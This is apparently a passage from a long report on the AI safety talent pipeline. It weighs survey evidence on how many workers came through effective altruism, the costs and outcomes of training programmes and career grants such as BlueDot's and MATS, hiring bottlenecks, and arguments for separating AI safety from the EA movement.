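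| Open Philanthropy (Bergal) | 2023 | 329 people working on global catastrophic risks, or likely to | The four biggest influences on their careers, with no list to choose from | 25% named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours and 12% named EA conferences |
| AE Studio (AE Studio) | Early 2024 | About 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists | Demographics, personality and opinions | A comparison between the two groups |

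The 2020 Open Philanthropy survey is good evidence about a small and unusual group. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) reports that 61% of respondents had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities, and 39% had or were working towards a doctorate. Respondents also rated their involvement in EA on a five-point scale, from having heard of it to helping lead a group or working for an EA organisation. They were much more involved than the people in the EA Survey, but Rose attributes this to how Open Philanthropy chose them. Because it invited engaged effective altruists, their high involvement is weak evidence about the whole field.

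Within that group, the survey did find large differences between recruiters. The student groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 40–55% of the credit that respondents gave to EA groups of all kinds. By one measure, conversations with particular people received about 30% of all credit, compared with 40% for organisations. Rose cautions that the survey mostly collected success stories. Someone who encountered EA, disliked it and abandoned AI safety as a result would probably not have been invited to take part.

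In 2023, 60% of respondents named at least one project or organisation that Bergal's team was funding among their top four influences. She cautions that the team had found some respondents through the same organisations it was evaluating, and that people answering a funder's survey may naturally think of the projects it funds. The sample also included people working on other catastrophic risks, such as pandemics, and people early in their careers who hadn't yet joined the field.

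Some of the projects counted in the 60% concern only AI safety, so that figure doesn't measure EA's share. Bergal's list of common answers gives a rough range. Seven of the items are plainly EA: 80,000 Hours, EA conferences, the EA Forum, the Centre for Effective Altruism, and the writing of Peter Singer, Will MacAskill and Toby Ord. The share of respondents who named at least one of these could be anywhere from 20%, if the answers overlapped as much as possible, to 50%, if nobody named more than one. Including university groups would raise the range to 25–75%, but the list doesn't separate EA groups from AI safety groups.

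Respondents named specialised AI safety training much less often, with 2% naming MATS and 2% the online AGI Safety Fundamentals course. Both were new at the time, and Bergal says the survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, so a survey today could give very different results.

The EA Survey found that 80,000 Hours helped bring half of effective altruists into EA. This doesn't show how AI safety staff enter their field, because the survey leaves out everyone in AI safety who has no connection to EA and includes many people who don't work in AI safety, such as donors to malaria charities.

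AE Studio's *Survey for alignment researchers!* comes closest to sampling researchers directly. It invited people to answer anonymously and rewarded them with donations to alignment organisations, which totalled about $10,000 across this and related surveys. An open call can reach researchers whom Open Philanthropy's advisers had never met, but it also favours people with spare time and an interest in surveys. Answers came from 250 effective altruists and 125 researchers, but these counts don't show how much the two groups overlap.

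### Is EA's share falling?

These surveys can't be used to show a trend because they sampled different people and used different questions. Even the two Open Philanthropy surveys, which used similar methods, have published results in different units. Rose reports shares of total credit, while Bergal reports the percentage of people who named each influence, so a drop between the two figures would not show that an influence had declined.

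We can infer that many of the people Open Philanthropy considered promising had help from EA groups, events or advisers in entering this kind of work between about 2015 and 2022. That doesn't show what share of today's AI safety staff identify as effective altruists, or what share first heard of the field through EA.

As the field grows, the old surveys become less informative every year. Taking McAleese's totals at face value, at least 700 of the 1,100 FTEs in 2025 were added after 2022, and these newcomers are the people about whom there is the least evidence. Suppose that 80% of the original 400 came through EA and that all 400 stayed. The share of the field that came through EA would then be 29% in 2025 if none of the newcomers did, and 93% if all of them did.

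Bergal thinks that many more people came to AI safety through EA before 2023, and that it is now more common to encounter AI safety directly. Her impression deserves some weight because she talks to many new entrants and helps decide which recruitment projects to fund. It also fits the timing, since millions of people began using chatbots around then and could see for themselves that AI might matter. But she gives no figures, and people who first hear about the risk from the news may still find a job through 80,000 Hours.

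Application numbers don't show how people came to AI safety either. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, received thousands of applications for one round of its fellowship. That shows interest, but an applicant might have heard about the fellowship from an EA student group, a professor or a job advertisement.

A better survey would draw a random sample from the staff lists of nonprofits, universities, governments and companies. It would ask separately how people first heard of AI safety, who helped them get their first paid job in it, and whether they consider themselves effective altruists. Repeating the same questions every two years would show whether the answers change.

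### Routes that don't begin with EA

Machine learning departments are the most obvious alternative. A doctoral student may start with a technical problem, such as why small changes to an image make a classifier mislabel it, and then move to the safety of more capable models. Maksym Andriushchenko finished a doctorate in machine learning in Switzerland in 2024, joined a research institute in Tübingen in 2025 and is now building an AI safety group there. The ELLIS Institute's *PI Maksym Andriushchenko awarded funding from Coefficient Giving* (2026) announced $1 million for his research.

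The same funder supports established academics. The University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) reports a grant of $412,500 over two years for a team working on safer AI agents. These researchers trained outside the EA pipeline, but their safety groups depend partly on EA-linked money. If that money stopped, the students and assistants they had planned to hire might never enter the field.

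Some programmes recruit academics into AI safety without EA's people or its main donor. In Canada, the research organisation CIFAR gives grants to emerging scholars through the national AI safety institute's research programme, on subjects from misinformation to the use of AI in science. The industry-backed AI Safety Fund chose one group of grantees from more than 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. They included a University of Illinois team that tests whether AI agents can carry out cyberattacks. Neither programme is large, but university researchers will propose safety projects when funding is available.

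Governments recruit for a different mix of skills. McAleese counts 50 FTEs at the European AI Office, all non-technical, and 25 non-technical FTEs at AISI. Officials who write rules or negotiate with companies can come from law or the civil service without attending a student group on AI risk. The headcounts don't include people's previous jobs, so the number who did is unknown.

Companies also hire outside the EA network, but some of their safety staff come from its core. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes leaving the field's largest grantmaker after almost seven years to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. A company now pays his salary, so he would look independent of EA in a funding table. But if EA stopped producing people like him, Anthropic would have to find them elsewhere. Companies have the money to do so, and could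 also hire staff from nonprofits that can't match their pay.

### A new supply of mathematicians

Mathematicians were an unlikely source of recruits for AI safety until AI began doing some of their work. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* describes academics alarmed by amateurs who use AI models to prove significant theorems, and senior researchers leaving for AI companies. A year earlier, the author's colleagues responded to warnings about AI with disbelief. Many still do, but now they also ask what they should do about it.

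In July 2026, Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. He then announced that he would leave for San Francisco to work on AI safety at OpenAI, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*. One machine learning professor compared this to hiring the footballer Lionel Messi as a project manager, since great mathematicians may not be equally good at safety research.

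Tsimerman is now scientific director of a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which plans to develop reusable methods for quantifying AI's risks. It will bring up to 30 mathematics faculty members to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with the engineers and researchers building the most advanced models (Hemmadi, 2026, *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*). Thirty people for half a year is 15 FTEs, about 1% of McAleese's total. The longer-term effect could be much larger if they go back to their universities and supervise students who work on AI safety.

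These mathematicians have established careers and a strong reason of their own to care about AI, so they fall outside the narrow definition unless an EA group or adviser persuaded them. But Coefficient is providing the institute's first $10 million, so they, like the academics in Tübingen and Waterloo, would add people to the field without adding a new donor.

### Which vacancies would be hardest to fill

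If EA's groups and advisers disappeared, many research jobs would still attract candidates. 80,000 Hours says that some AI safety jobs already draw hundreds of applicants, but that few applicants have what employers want, and those few tend to receive several offers. Employers would probably have to spend more time training people who knew machine learning or policy but little about AI risk.

Recruitment and operations jobs could be a bigger problem. While thousands of people were applying for the IAPS fellowship, only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run it. 80,000 Hours considers dedication to AI safety critical for these jobs, and thinks they offer weaker career prospects outside the field than research or policy does. EA has been good at finding dedicated people who will take them despite that drawback. Computer science departments can supply researchers without trying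 to, but they have little reason to produce people who want to organise a fellowship.

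## How training programmes work and who pays for them

People often enter AI safety through several programmes in a row, and one funder may pay for more than one of them. Alexandra Souly was a software engineer at Microsoft when she took a course from BlueDot Impact and decided to change careers. A grant from what is now Coefficient Giving, the field's largest EA-linked funder, let her leave her job and take a master's degree in machine learning, according to the funder's *Career development and transition funding*. She then interned at the Center for Human-Compatible AI and now works at the British government's AISI, where she investigates whether advanced models show signs of misalignment.

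The full training sequence is an introductory course, a technical course, a research fellowship with a mentor, a grant to cover living costs, and then a job. Few people go through every stage. Programmes at different stages select different people, cost very different amounts, and would have different prospects if EA-linked money stopped.

### Courses

BlueDot has trained over 10,000 people since 2022. Its courses are free, and it calls them the main entry point into the field. In 2023 they took about five hours a week for two to three months. BlueDot Impact's *Who we are* explains that BlueDot chose this schedule because it expected the most skilled students to have demanding jobs already. Each course now takes 25 to 40 hours in total, and students can finish one in an intensive week. Admission rates are fairly high for the field. In March 2025 BlueDot was accepting 28% of applicants to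 its alignment course and 47% to its governance course.

BlueDot Impact raised $5 million and trained 3,500 people in 2024. If it spent everything it raised that year, the cost per student was roughly $1,400.

BlueDot Impact's employment figures are hard to reconcile. It advertises that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, which would mean 2,500 people if it were true of all 10,000 students. But BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety* counts only "100s" of former students now working on making AI go well, and 80,000 Hours put the number in full-time AI safety roles at nearly 1,000. The figures may be compatible if the 25% covers only recent students who finished a course, or includes jobs outside AI safety. BlueDot produced the 25% figure itself and doesn't compare its graduates with similar people who didn't take a course. Some of its students, who have included technical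 staff at leading AI companies and government policymakers, may have been doing relevant work before they enrolled.

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches people with technical ability the machine learning engineering that alignment research requires. In January 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of £845,790 to ARENA, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*. If that paid for 90 places, for example, each would cost about £9,400, several times as much as a BlueDot course. An in-person programme has to pay for teachers, space and often accommodation, while an online course mainly needs people to lead discussions.

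The same donor supports other training programmes. Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Global Catastrophic Risks"* lists $954,911 in June 2025 for ML4Good's AI safety bootcamps and $227,000 for Successif, which helps experienced professionals move into the field. Successif's clients may have no connection to effective altruism, but EA-linked money helps pay for the advice they receive.

### Fellowships with a mentor

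Fellowships are much harder to get into than courses. MATS matches promising researchers with experienced ones, who supervise their projects. The Anthropic Fellows Program offers similar mentoring, but Anthropic pays for it and provides supervisors from its own staff. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) runs full-time, three-month policy fellowships and reports that a record 74 people took part in 2025.

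Many technical fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field have written about hiring over the past three years. Żurek entered the field through a fellowship and had been in it for four months when she published the review. She expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish these programmes in 2026. The field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025, so it may train more people in 2026 than it employed in 2025.

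The best-known employment figure comes from MATS, which reports that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni went on to work on AI safety and 10% founded an AI safety organisation. Chris Clay, who has studied the talent pipeline, also arrived at around 80% using figures from several technical and governance programmes. Both Clay and Żurek advise caution about his number. Żurek suspects that the true share across all advanced fellowships is lower, particularly for short or remote ones, because MATS is prestigious and its alumni may find jobs more easily.

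Simple arithmetic supports her. If 80% of the people finishing fellowships in 2026 found AI safety jobs, the field would need 1,600 to 2,000 openings, more than all the jobs in the 2025 count. The real gap is smaller, because that count missed some organisations and some people do two or three fellowships before finding a job. Still, the field would have to grow extremely fast for 80% of all fellows to find jobs in it.

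Neither figure comes with a comparison group. Alumni of a programme that accepts 3% of its applicants are likely to do well even if it teaches them nothing, because they were unusually capable and determined when they arrived. If, for example, 50% of the people who narrowly missed a place at MATS also found work in AI safety, MATS would have added about 30 workers for every 100 fellows, rather than 80. MATS argued in a 2024 report that the programme changed many careers, but alumni's accounts of what they would have done otherwise are weaker evidence than what similar applicants actually did. Fellowships with more good applicants than places could go further and admit borderline applicants by lottery, then compare those admitted with those rejected a few years later.

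### From applicants to added workers

A hypothetical AI safety fellowship accepts 60 of its 2,000 applicants, or 3%. Each place costs $50,000, covering a stipend, supervision, an office and computing, so the programme costs $3 million. If 80% of the fellows find jobs in AI safety, 48 people enter the field. If three-quarters of those are still there after three years, the programme has produced 36 lasting careers, at about $83,000 each.

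Some of the 36 would have entered the field anyway, and a donor should count only those who wouldn't have:

cost per added worker = cost per place ÷ (share who find jobs × share who stay × share who would not have entered otherwise)

| Share who would have entered anyway | Added workers | Cost per added worker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | $83,000 |
| Half | 18 | $167,000 |
| Three-quarters | 9 | $333,000 |

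If half the fellows would have entered the field anyway, the cost per added worker doubles. That may still be good value. A post at the Calder Institute costs $200,000 a year, so finding and training someone who stays for three years would cost less than employing them for one year. Training may also help fellows who would have entered anyway to start sooner or do better work.

The calculation leaves out the time spent by rejected applicants, who make up nearly all of the 2,000 people who apply. If each application takes five hours, the applicants spend 10,000 hours in total, equivalent to more than five people working full time for a year.

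The calculation also assumes that a job exists for each added worker. If the fellows take posts that other good candidates would have filled, the programme changes who works in the field without making it larger. In that case, the programme helps only if the fellows are better than the people they displace, or if the displaced candidates find other safety jobs.

Programmes that produce founders are more likely to create jobs. At MATS's rate, six of our 60 fellows would start organisations. If two of those organisations survived and each grew to ten staff, they would provide 20 jobs, more than the 18 added workers in the middle row. The two organisations would need about $4 million a year in total, probably from the donors who fund the rest of the field.

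A careful donor would not add up the successes that different programmes report, because several programmes can count the same person. BlueDot could count Souly because she took its course, Coefficient because it paid for her degree, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI because it gave her an internship. Together they would report three successes, but they would have added only one worker to AISI, or none if she would have joined without their help.

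### BlueDot's money and its grants

In 2021, BlueDot was a set of reading groups in Cambridge. According to Manifund, it has since raised $71 million, and its chief executive said in October 2026 that it had grown from 6 to 20 people in six months and would reach about 50 within a year. It has moved its headquarters to San Francisco, where it is building a campus for more than 200 people.

Most of BlueDot's identifiable funding comes from Coefficient's three-year grant of $25.6 million, which Good Ventures dates to June 2025. BlueDot says it raised $25 million in 2025, so this grant accounted for practically all of it. Open Philanthropy had earlier given BlueDot £300,000 (about $389,000), and supported it in 2022 and 2024.

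An older description of BlueDot Impact put the total raised at $35 million. The source of the other $36 million is unclear, so Coefficient provided at least 37% of the $71 million and possibly nearly all of it.

BlueDot will need more large gifts to carry out its plans. At Calder's average cost per employee, 50 staff would cost $10 million a year. BlueDot has also made roughly $12 million in grants, almost all in 2026. Employing 50 staff and making the same amount in grants each year would cost about $22 million annually, while Coefficient's three-year grant provides about $8.5 million. BlueDot could reduce its grants quickly if it ran short, but this would first affect people planning to change careers.

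BlueDot's first 77 rapid grants averaged about $650 and went mostly to people taking or helping to teach its courses, according to *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants*. Most of the grants paid for computing and access to AI models, so that recipients could test a model or repeat a published experiment. BlueDot now offers up to $20,000 for projects, events, travel and community work, and the application takes about 15 minutes.

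BlueDot Impact's *Grants* reports a total of nearly 1,500 grants. Its figures are more recent than the November ones given earlier. The averages below use BlueDot's rounded sums.

| Type of grant | Number | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid | 1,359 | $4.3 million | $3,200 |
| Career transition | 84 | $5.3 million | $63,000 |
| Seed, for new projects and organisations | 19 | $1.5 million | $79,000 |
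| Media | 11 | $0.8 million | $73,000 |
| **Total** | **1,473** | **$11.9 million** | **$8,100** |

Rapid grants make up 92% of BlueDot's grants but only 36% of the money. Since 1 November, the number of career transition grants has fallen by 11 and a new media category has appeared with 11 grants, so BlueDot seems to have reclassified some career transition grants as media grants. Some of the money goes to work on biological threats, so not every grant adds someone to AI safety.

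BlueDot's career transition grants require recipients to work on the transition full time, send weekly updates and attend regular check-ins. Those who find a full-time job early must return the unspent money. Applicants need to show evidence of recent action, such as research or technical work, but don't need a background in AI safety or to have attended a BlueDot course. The totals count grants rather than the jobs people took afterwards, and most of the grants are too recent to provide much evidence about lasting careers.

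We can still estimate the cost of adding one worker to the field. At the average of $63,000, if 60% of recipients found lasting work in the field and half of those would have done so anyway, each added worker would cost $210,000. This is higher than the figure for the invented fellowship because the grants pay for more of each person's time and the assumed success rate is no better.

### What changed when BlueDot took over career grants

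Coefficient ran its own career development programme for years. In May 2026 it began reviewing applications jointly with BlueDot, but still made the final decisions. It handed over to BlueDot in September and now directs applicants there. Coefficient's description of its old programme and BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* give different terms.

| Term | Coefficient's programme | BlueDot's career transition grants |
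|---|---|---|
| Master's degrees and doctorates | Funded | Generally not funded |
| Part-time study | Sometimes funded | Not funded |
| Countries | Any | 23 excluded, including India and China |
| Need for the money | Coefficient could refuse people who had equivalent funding | The grant should improve the transition but needn't be essential |
| Time to a decision | Aim of six weeks | About two weeks |

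These differences would have affected some of the four past recipients whom Coefficient profiles as success stories. Three of them received money for a degree or for part-time study. Souly used hers for a master's degree. Cecil Abungu, a constitutional lawyer who moved into AI governance, received a second grant for his doctorate at Cambridge, and said he would otherwise probably have had to do other work to pay for it. Robi Rahman spent four months on part-time study and internships while finishing a master's degree. He might qualify for a rapid grant from BlueDot today. Only Bryce Cai, who joined the biosecurity organisation SecureBio after a few months of funded exploration, clearly fits the new career grants.

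BlueDot reasonably defends its rule by arguing that a degree is rarely the fastest way into the work. The rule matters more to people who need qualifications for a government or university job, and to people who can't leave their job for months without pay. The country restriction could be more serious, because India and China have many skilled engineers. An applicant in Bangalore could have asked Coefficient for support in 2025 but can't receive a grant from BlueDot now.

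So the handover has changed some decisions without adding another decision-maker. At the start of 2026, someone who wanted to change careers could apply to both Coefficient and BlueDot, and each might spot promise the other missed. Now an applicant whom BlueDot wrongly rejects can't turn to Coefficient's programme. The loss of independent judgement is probably modest, though, because the two had been reviewing applications together since May.

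Coefficient's staff no longer pick each recipient, but they still influence the programme's budget because they can decide how much to give BlueDot when the current grants end. If Coefficient left the field, the programme would lose its main known source of money.

Individuals can also apply to Halcyon Futures, the GTR AI Safety Fund and the Transformative AI Fund. Halcyon, which starts and funds new organisations, offers career transition grants of up to $500,000 and claims to have supported 200 career transitions, though applicants can reach it only by email. None of the three has yet reported a volume of small grants close to BlueDot's.

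BlueDot is also expanding into other stages of the pipeline. BlueDot Impact's *Programs* describes an eight-week Deep Field Fellowship in San Francisco that covers flights, housing and food, and an Incubator Week in which pairs of would-be founders can win up to $200,000. The 50 past incubator participants have raised more than $10 million from outside funders. BlueDot can introduce seed grant recipients to Coefficient and Longview Philanthropy.

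A newcomer could therefore take a BlueDot course, live on a BlueDot grant, join a BlueDot fellowship and start an organisation with BlueDot's money. This is convenient, and staff who have watched someone work for months can judge them better than a stranger reading a short application. But one poor first impression could also lose a newcomer several opportunities, especially if they know nobody else in the field.

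### Too few mentors and jobs

The number of mentors limits how many researchers the field can train. With four fellows per mentor, training 2,000 fellows at once would require 500 mentors. Training them in three equal groups over the year would require about 170. The 2025 count found only about 600 full-time equivalents doing technical work in the whole field, and many of those people were beginners.

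The shortage continues after the fellowship. John Teichman of MATS interviewed hiring managers and concluded that organisations with few experienced researchers become extremely selective. They have nobody to supervise a new recruit, so they look for people who can work independently from the start. Żurek adds that advances in AI are shifting demand towards senior staff, presumably because AI models can do more of the routine work that juniors used to learn on. A programme that produced supervisors would therefore help more than another one for junior researchers. Research managers are especially scarce, and a good one needn't be an outstanding researcher.

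Security specialists are scarce too. AI companies sought information security skills in nearly half of their jobs on the 80,000 Hours job board, according to a recent analysis that Żurek cites. Very few programmes train people for this work. Recruits could come from banks or software companies, and may have had no contact with effective altruists.

Some AI safety posts stay empty for months despite attracting many applicants. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and 7 leaders and recruitment specialists already in it. One organisation received 670 applications for one special projects job. A hiring manager said that each round usually included at least 20 candidates who looked qualified to advance at once.

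Employers have reasons to hesitate before hiring. They describe applications written with AI that match the job description too perfectly, and one recruiter met candidates who couldn't discuss the experience on their own CVs. Some candidates with impressive backgrounds did surprisingly badly in work trials. A bad hire can do real harm in an organisation of ten people.

But the selection process also puts off good applicants. One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests that took a total of eight hours. Someone with children and a mortgage may give up long before then. Most of the professionals came to the research interviews through an earlier article about the same problem, so frustrated applicants are probably overrepresented. Even so, employers who worry that AI could become dangerous within a few years should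 consider what they lose when a post stays empty for one of those years.

Five people involved in hiring described questions that were meant to assess candidates' values but in practice tested their familiarity with the EA community, including which events they had attended, which programmes they had completed and whether they knew its vocabulary. An experienced manager can do badly on such questions and be no less committed to safety. These questions make the field's staffing more dependent on EA than its job advertisements suggest, because candidates from outside EA may still have to learn to talk like its members.

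One public health worker with more than 20 years' experience said several people in AI safety had told her that former government employees were too rigid and bound by rules. Much of her work, however, had involved making quick decisions with poor information. The field can hardly replace EA's recruits with former government employees if employers reject them for this reason.

### Researchers, managers and policy staff

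Chris Clay argued in 2025 that the pipeline is built for researchers even though the field most needs other people. He counted more than 20 full-time fellowships. Only three of them were for non-researchers, and each of those three accepted no more than 2% of applicants. In his account, fellowships select people for their research ability and give them contacts, a recognised credential and a reason to stay. He argues that organisations later hire them to manage teams or campaign for laws, which may be their second-best skill, while people who would have been excellent managers fail to get in or conclude that the field has no place for them.

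Clay gave the example of two candidates for a senior management job. One did MATS, became a researcher and was later promoted to manage other researchers. The other has a business degree and years of management experience at a technology company, and discovered AI safety in mid-career. He thought many employers would prefer the first candidate, who looked more committed because of MATS.

A hiring manager who replied to Clay would also choose the former researcher, but for a different reason: a researcher can learn to manage people, while a manager without technical knowledge will struggle to judge which projects deserve priority. This argument is persuasive for someone leading a research team, but much less so for someone running a fellowship, an office or a political campaign, who needs good judgement about people more than an understanding of neural networks.

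Clay's argument is stronger for managers and organisers than for policy staff. Żurek found roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance and policy, and guesses that they train several hundred people a year. Some of these fellowships teach research, which may explain part of the difference from Clay's count. The programmes also face other limits, because a government job may require citizenship, a security clearance, a law degree or living in Washington or Brussels. At least a few left places unfilled, though most had plenty of applicants.

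There is far less training for managers and organisers. Żurek writes that organisations can usually hire finance and legal staff from outside, but that people who run programmes or manage recruitment often need to understand the field. Newcomers are supposed to gain that understanding in a fellowship, but most fellowships are aimed at researchers. This makes personal connections the most promising way in, which favours people already inside the community.

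The obvious remedy would be a fellowship that places trainees in operations jobs at several organisations. One obstacle is that a weak trainee can do more harm in operations than in research, where they mostly waste a mentor's time. An operations trainee might lose a visa application or fail to pay the staff. Larger organisations could manage this risk more easily because they have experienced people to check the work.

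The Astra fellowship has a track for people who want to build the field, which gave Żurek six months of mentoring. The new Generator Residency trains generalists, and Kairos, which supports university groups, encourages student organisers to consider field-building as a career.

The field could also recruit organisers from other movements. Żurek wrote that there were almost no groups of experienced field-builders outside AI safety, except perhaps among EA community organisers. A commenter replied that the environmental, labour and religious movements employ tens of thousands of people who build networks and organise volunteers. Żurek agreed that they exist but said employers had no obvious place to find them. A recruiter could solve that problem, which would give AI safety a supply of organisers that doesn't depend on EA.

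### Who could pay if EA-linked donors left

Most of the programmes that recruit outside EA still depend on its donors. BlueDot's courses are open to people who have never heard of the movement, ARENA looks for technical ability, and Successif works with mid-career professionals. Coefficient has supported all three, and it also invites proposals from other training and mentoring programmes. The Anthropic Fellows Program is the clear exception, because Anthropic can pay for it from company funds.

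The table gives a judgement about what would happen within a year if EA-linked money stopped.

| Programme or stage | Most plausible replacement | Would it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot's courses | Reserves, volunteers and fees from employers | Yes, though smaller |
| ARENA | Universities, AISI or AI companies | Partly |
| MATS | AI companies and non-EA foundations | Partly |
| Anthropic Fellows | None needed | Yes |
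| GovAI's policy fellowships | Governments and non-EA foundations | Partly |
| Career transition grants | GTR AI Safety Fund and a few small programmes | Mostly not |

Introductory courses are the easiest to save because they are cheap and students can take them while working. An employer might well pay $1,400 to teach an engineer about AI risk, but students and people between jobs would find that harder to afford. Volunteers could also run discussion groups with existing material, much as BlueDot's founders did in Cambridge.

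Public money could cover technical training fairly easily. The grant to ARENA equalled about 1.3% of AISI's budget in 2025/26, and AISI needs people with these skills. So far it has benefited from training that others paid for, as in Souly's case. A government department might restrict funding to British residents or to subjects close to its own work, which would limit who could take part. Universities could teach much of the same material, but a new degree takes time to approve and usually takes students longer to finish than a bootcamp.

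Fees from employers would pay for only part of a research fellowship. Suppose companies hired 15 of the 48 people who found jobs after our hypothetical programme and paid the programme $40,000 for each, a fifth of a $200,000 salary. It would receive $600,000, or 20% of its $3 million cost. Charging nonprofits the same fee would raise more, but much of that money would come from the donors whose departure caused the funding gap.

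AI companies could afford to fund training programmes in full, and they have a reason to, since they want to hire the graduates. Paying would give them more say over which subjects fellows studied and which mentors they met. If MATS closed and the Anthropic Fellows Program expanded to replace it, the field might train as many researchers as before, but more of them would begin their careers at Anthropic, whose models outsiders need to examine.

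Career transition grants are the least likely to find other funders. Companies can hire the people they want directly, governments rarely pay someone to spend six months finding out whether a career suits them, and universities support students rather than people between jobs. If these grants disappeared, people with savings could still change careers, as at least three of the professionals interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* did when they left well-paid jobs. People without savings would have to study in the evenings or stay in their current careers.

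## The case for and against separating AI safety from effective altruism

If effective altruists stopped funding AI safety, much of the field's training and advocacy would struggle to find other money. Some effective altruists still think the two communities should become more separate, and in 2026 attacks from the White House gave AI safety organisations another reason to distance themselves from effective altruism.

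In *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, Tom Barnes proposed one way to separate the two. He wanted AI safety to grow among people who already work on AI and machine learning, while EA grew in other causes and as a movement about doing good in general. Effective altruists would then be one group among many in AI safety, as they are in animal welfare and global health. Barnes called this rough speculation. His proposal was about where each community should recruit, and he did not suggest that EA donors should stop funding AI safety.

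Most of the people who replied agreed with at least part of this, though several were more worried about EA than about AI safety. One compared EA to a university, where people find out what they want to work on and then leave to do it. Another had met global health workers at EA conferences who were no longer sure they belonged there. One commenter thought both sides would benefit from more distance. This commenter had met someone who completed an AI safety fellowship before learning that EA conferences discussed AI safety.

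One person instead wanted more overlap between AI safety and effective altruism, partly because hardly anyone had studied what advanced AI would mean for animals. Another went further than Barnes and argued that AI safety was no longer neglected, since governments had taken an interest and Britain's AI taskforce alone must have hired about a hundred people. That claim was probably premature, since McAleese's 2025 count included only 136 full-time equivalents across all governments, even if it missed some.

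### What 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism did

80,000 Hours, the EA movement's main career service, has moved closer to AI safety. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it announced that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. It planned to do less to build the EA community and little or no research on careers unrelated to AI. Its older articles would stay online, and its job board would still list other jobs but set a higher bar for them. AI had been its top-ranked problem since 2016, but now more of its staff's time would go to it.

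This gave AI safety a more dedicated recruiter, but the recruiter came out of EA and still chooses its priorities as EA does. Barnes had hoped new recruits would come from machine learning.

A commenter on the forum version of the announcement, who works on AI full time, objected that 80,000 Hours attracts people through a general interest in doing good. About 30% of effective altruists say they would not have got involved if the movement hadn't focused on their top cause, and for most of them that cause isn't existential risk. A new member of 80,000 Hours' staff conceded that the charity might be "eating the seed corn", or using up the community that supplies later recruits, but wanted organisations to act on what they believed about AI.

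That concession matters more now than it did in 2025. Until January 2026 the announcement referred to AGI "by 2030", but the charity now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. If AGI arrives later, a broad community has more time to produce people who are useful to AI safety.

The Centre for Effective Altruism, by contrast, promised in its 2025–26 strategy to promote EA's general principles rather than become an AI organisation. Its chief executive, Zachary Robinson, had written soon after taking the job that "EA is not AI safety". But the centre still gave AI more attention than any other cause. At its main conferences in 2023, 64% of the main-stage content about particular causes concerned existential risk, compared with 21% for global health and 15% for animal welfare.

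Money helps to explain this. When Robinson took over the Centre for Effective Altruism, most of its funding came from an Open Philanthropy team concerned mainly with dangerous new technologies, and he thought it would probably be wrong to spend that money on a conference purely about animals. So EA's central charity depends partly on donors' interest in AI, and a complete separation could leave it short of money to promote anything else.

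The two communities' recent growth suggests they have already begun to separate. The Centre for Effective Altruism reports that engagement with its programmes fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, then rose by 20–25% in 2025. AI safety was hiring quickly during that decline, but many of its recruits may have come through EA a few years earlier, and EA-linked donors paid for a lot of their jobs.

### What AI safety could gain

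Separating AI safety from EA might attract people who would never attend an EA event, or who would do badly in an interview that tests their familiarity with the movement. It could also help safety methods spread, since most of the engineers who would have to use them have no connection to EA.

Leaving EA wouldn't be enough to achieve that. In computer security, specialists often patch products that other people have built. AI safety could have the same problem if it left EA and became a separate discipline with its own conferences and journals. Barnes' proposal avoids this because his new recruits would already be working in machine learning.

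The field would also be less exposed to other people's scandals. Robinson points out that a scandal involving someone in AI safety can damage the credibility of animal welfare activists, and vice versa. After FTX's founder, once the best-known effective altruist, went to prison for fraud, the Centre for Effective Altruism came to see the movement's damaged reputation and its dependence on a few funders as its two biggest bottlenecks. But AI safety kept growing after FTX collapsed, and we can't tell how much faster it would have grown without the scandal.

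A more varied membership might also change which problems the field works on. Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who had advised President Biden on science policy, argued in a 2023 *Science* editorial, "AI safety on whose terms?", that the field's mostly technical agenda was inadequate. They said that limiting AI's dangers also meant studying the institutions and people around the technology.

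Barnes' version of separation would do little to satisfy Lazar and Nelson. Machine learning departments also prefer technical problems, so a field that recruited mainly from them might become even more technical. To address the criticism, AI safety would have to hire more lawyers, social scientists and people who know how companies and governments behave.

The philosopher Alice Crary (2026) argues that effective altruists treat good deeds as investments, and so seek calculable results within the present economic system when they should be asking whether the system itself does harm. If she is right, EA-linked grantmakers would tend to overlook work that challenges the power of wealthy companies. A commenter on Barnes' post similarly feared that these grantmakers would favour technical research and quiet policy work over AI ethics and campaigns for a pause.

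The record in AI safety fits this only partly. EA-linked donors have paid for theoretical research whose benefits nobody can calculate. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, about half the money was given on the advice of a panel concerned with concentrations of power, a subject close to Crary's, though the money came from two technology fortunes.

### What it could lose

Effective altruists supported AI safety when few other people would. Without them, people alarmed by the events of 2026 would have had far fewer experts to consult. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher quoted in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), goes further and says that without these pioneers nobody would take the issue very seriously today. That is too strong, because the worry is older than the movement and the events of 2026 would have alarmed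 people anyway.

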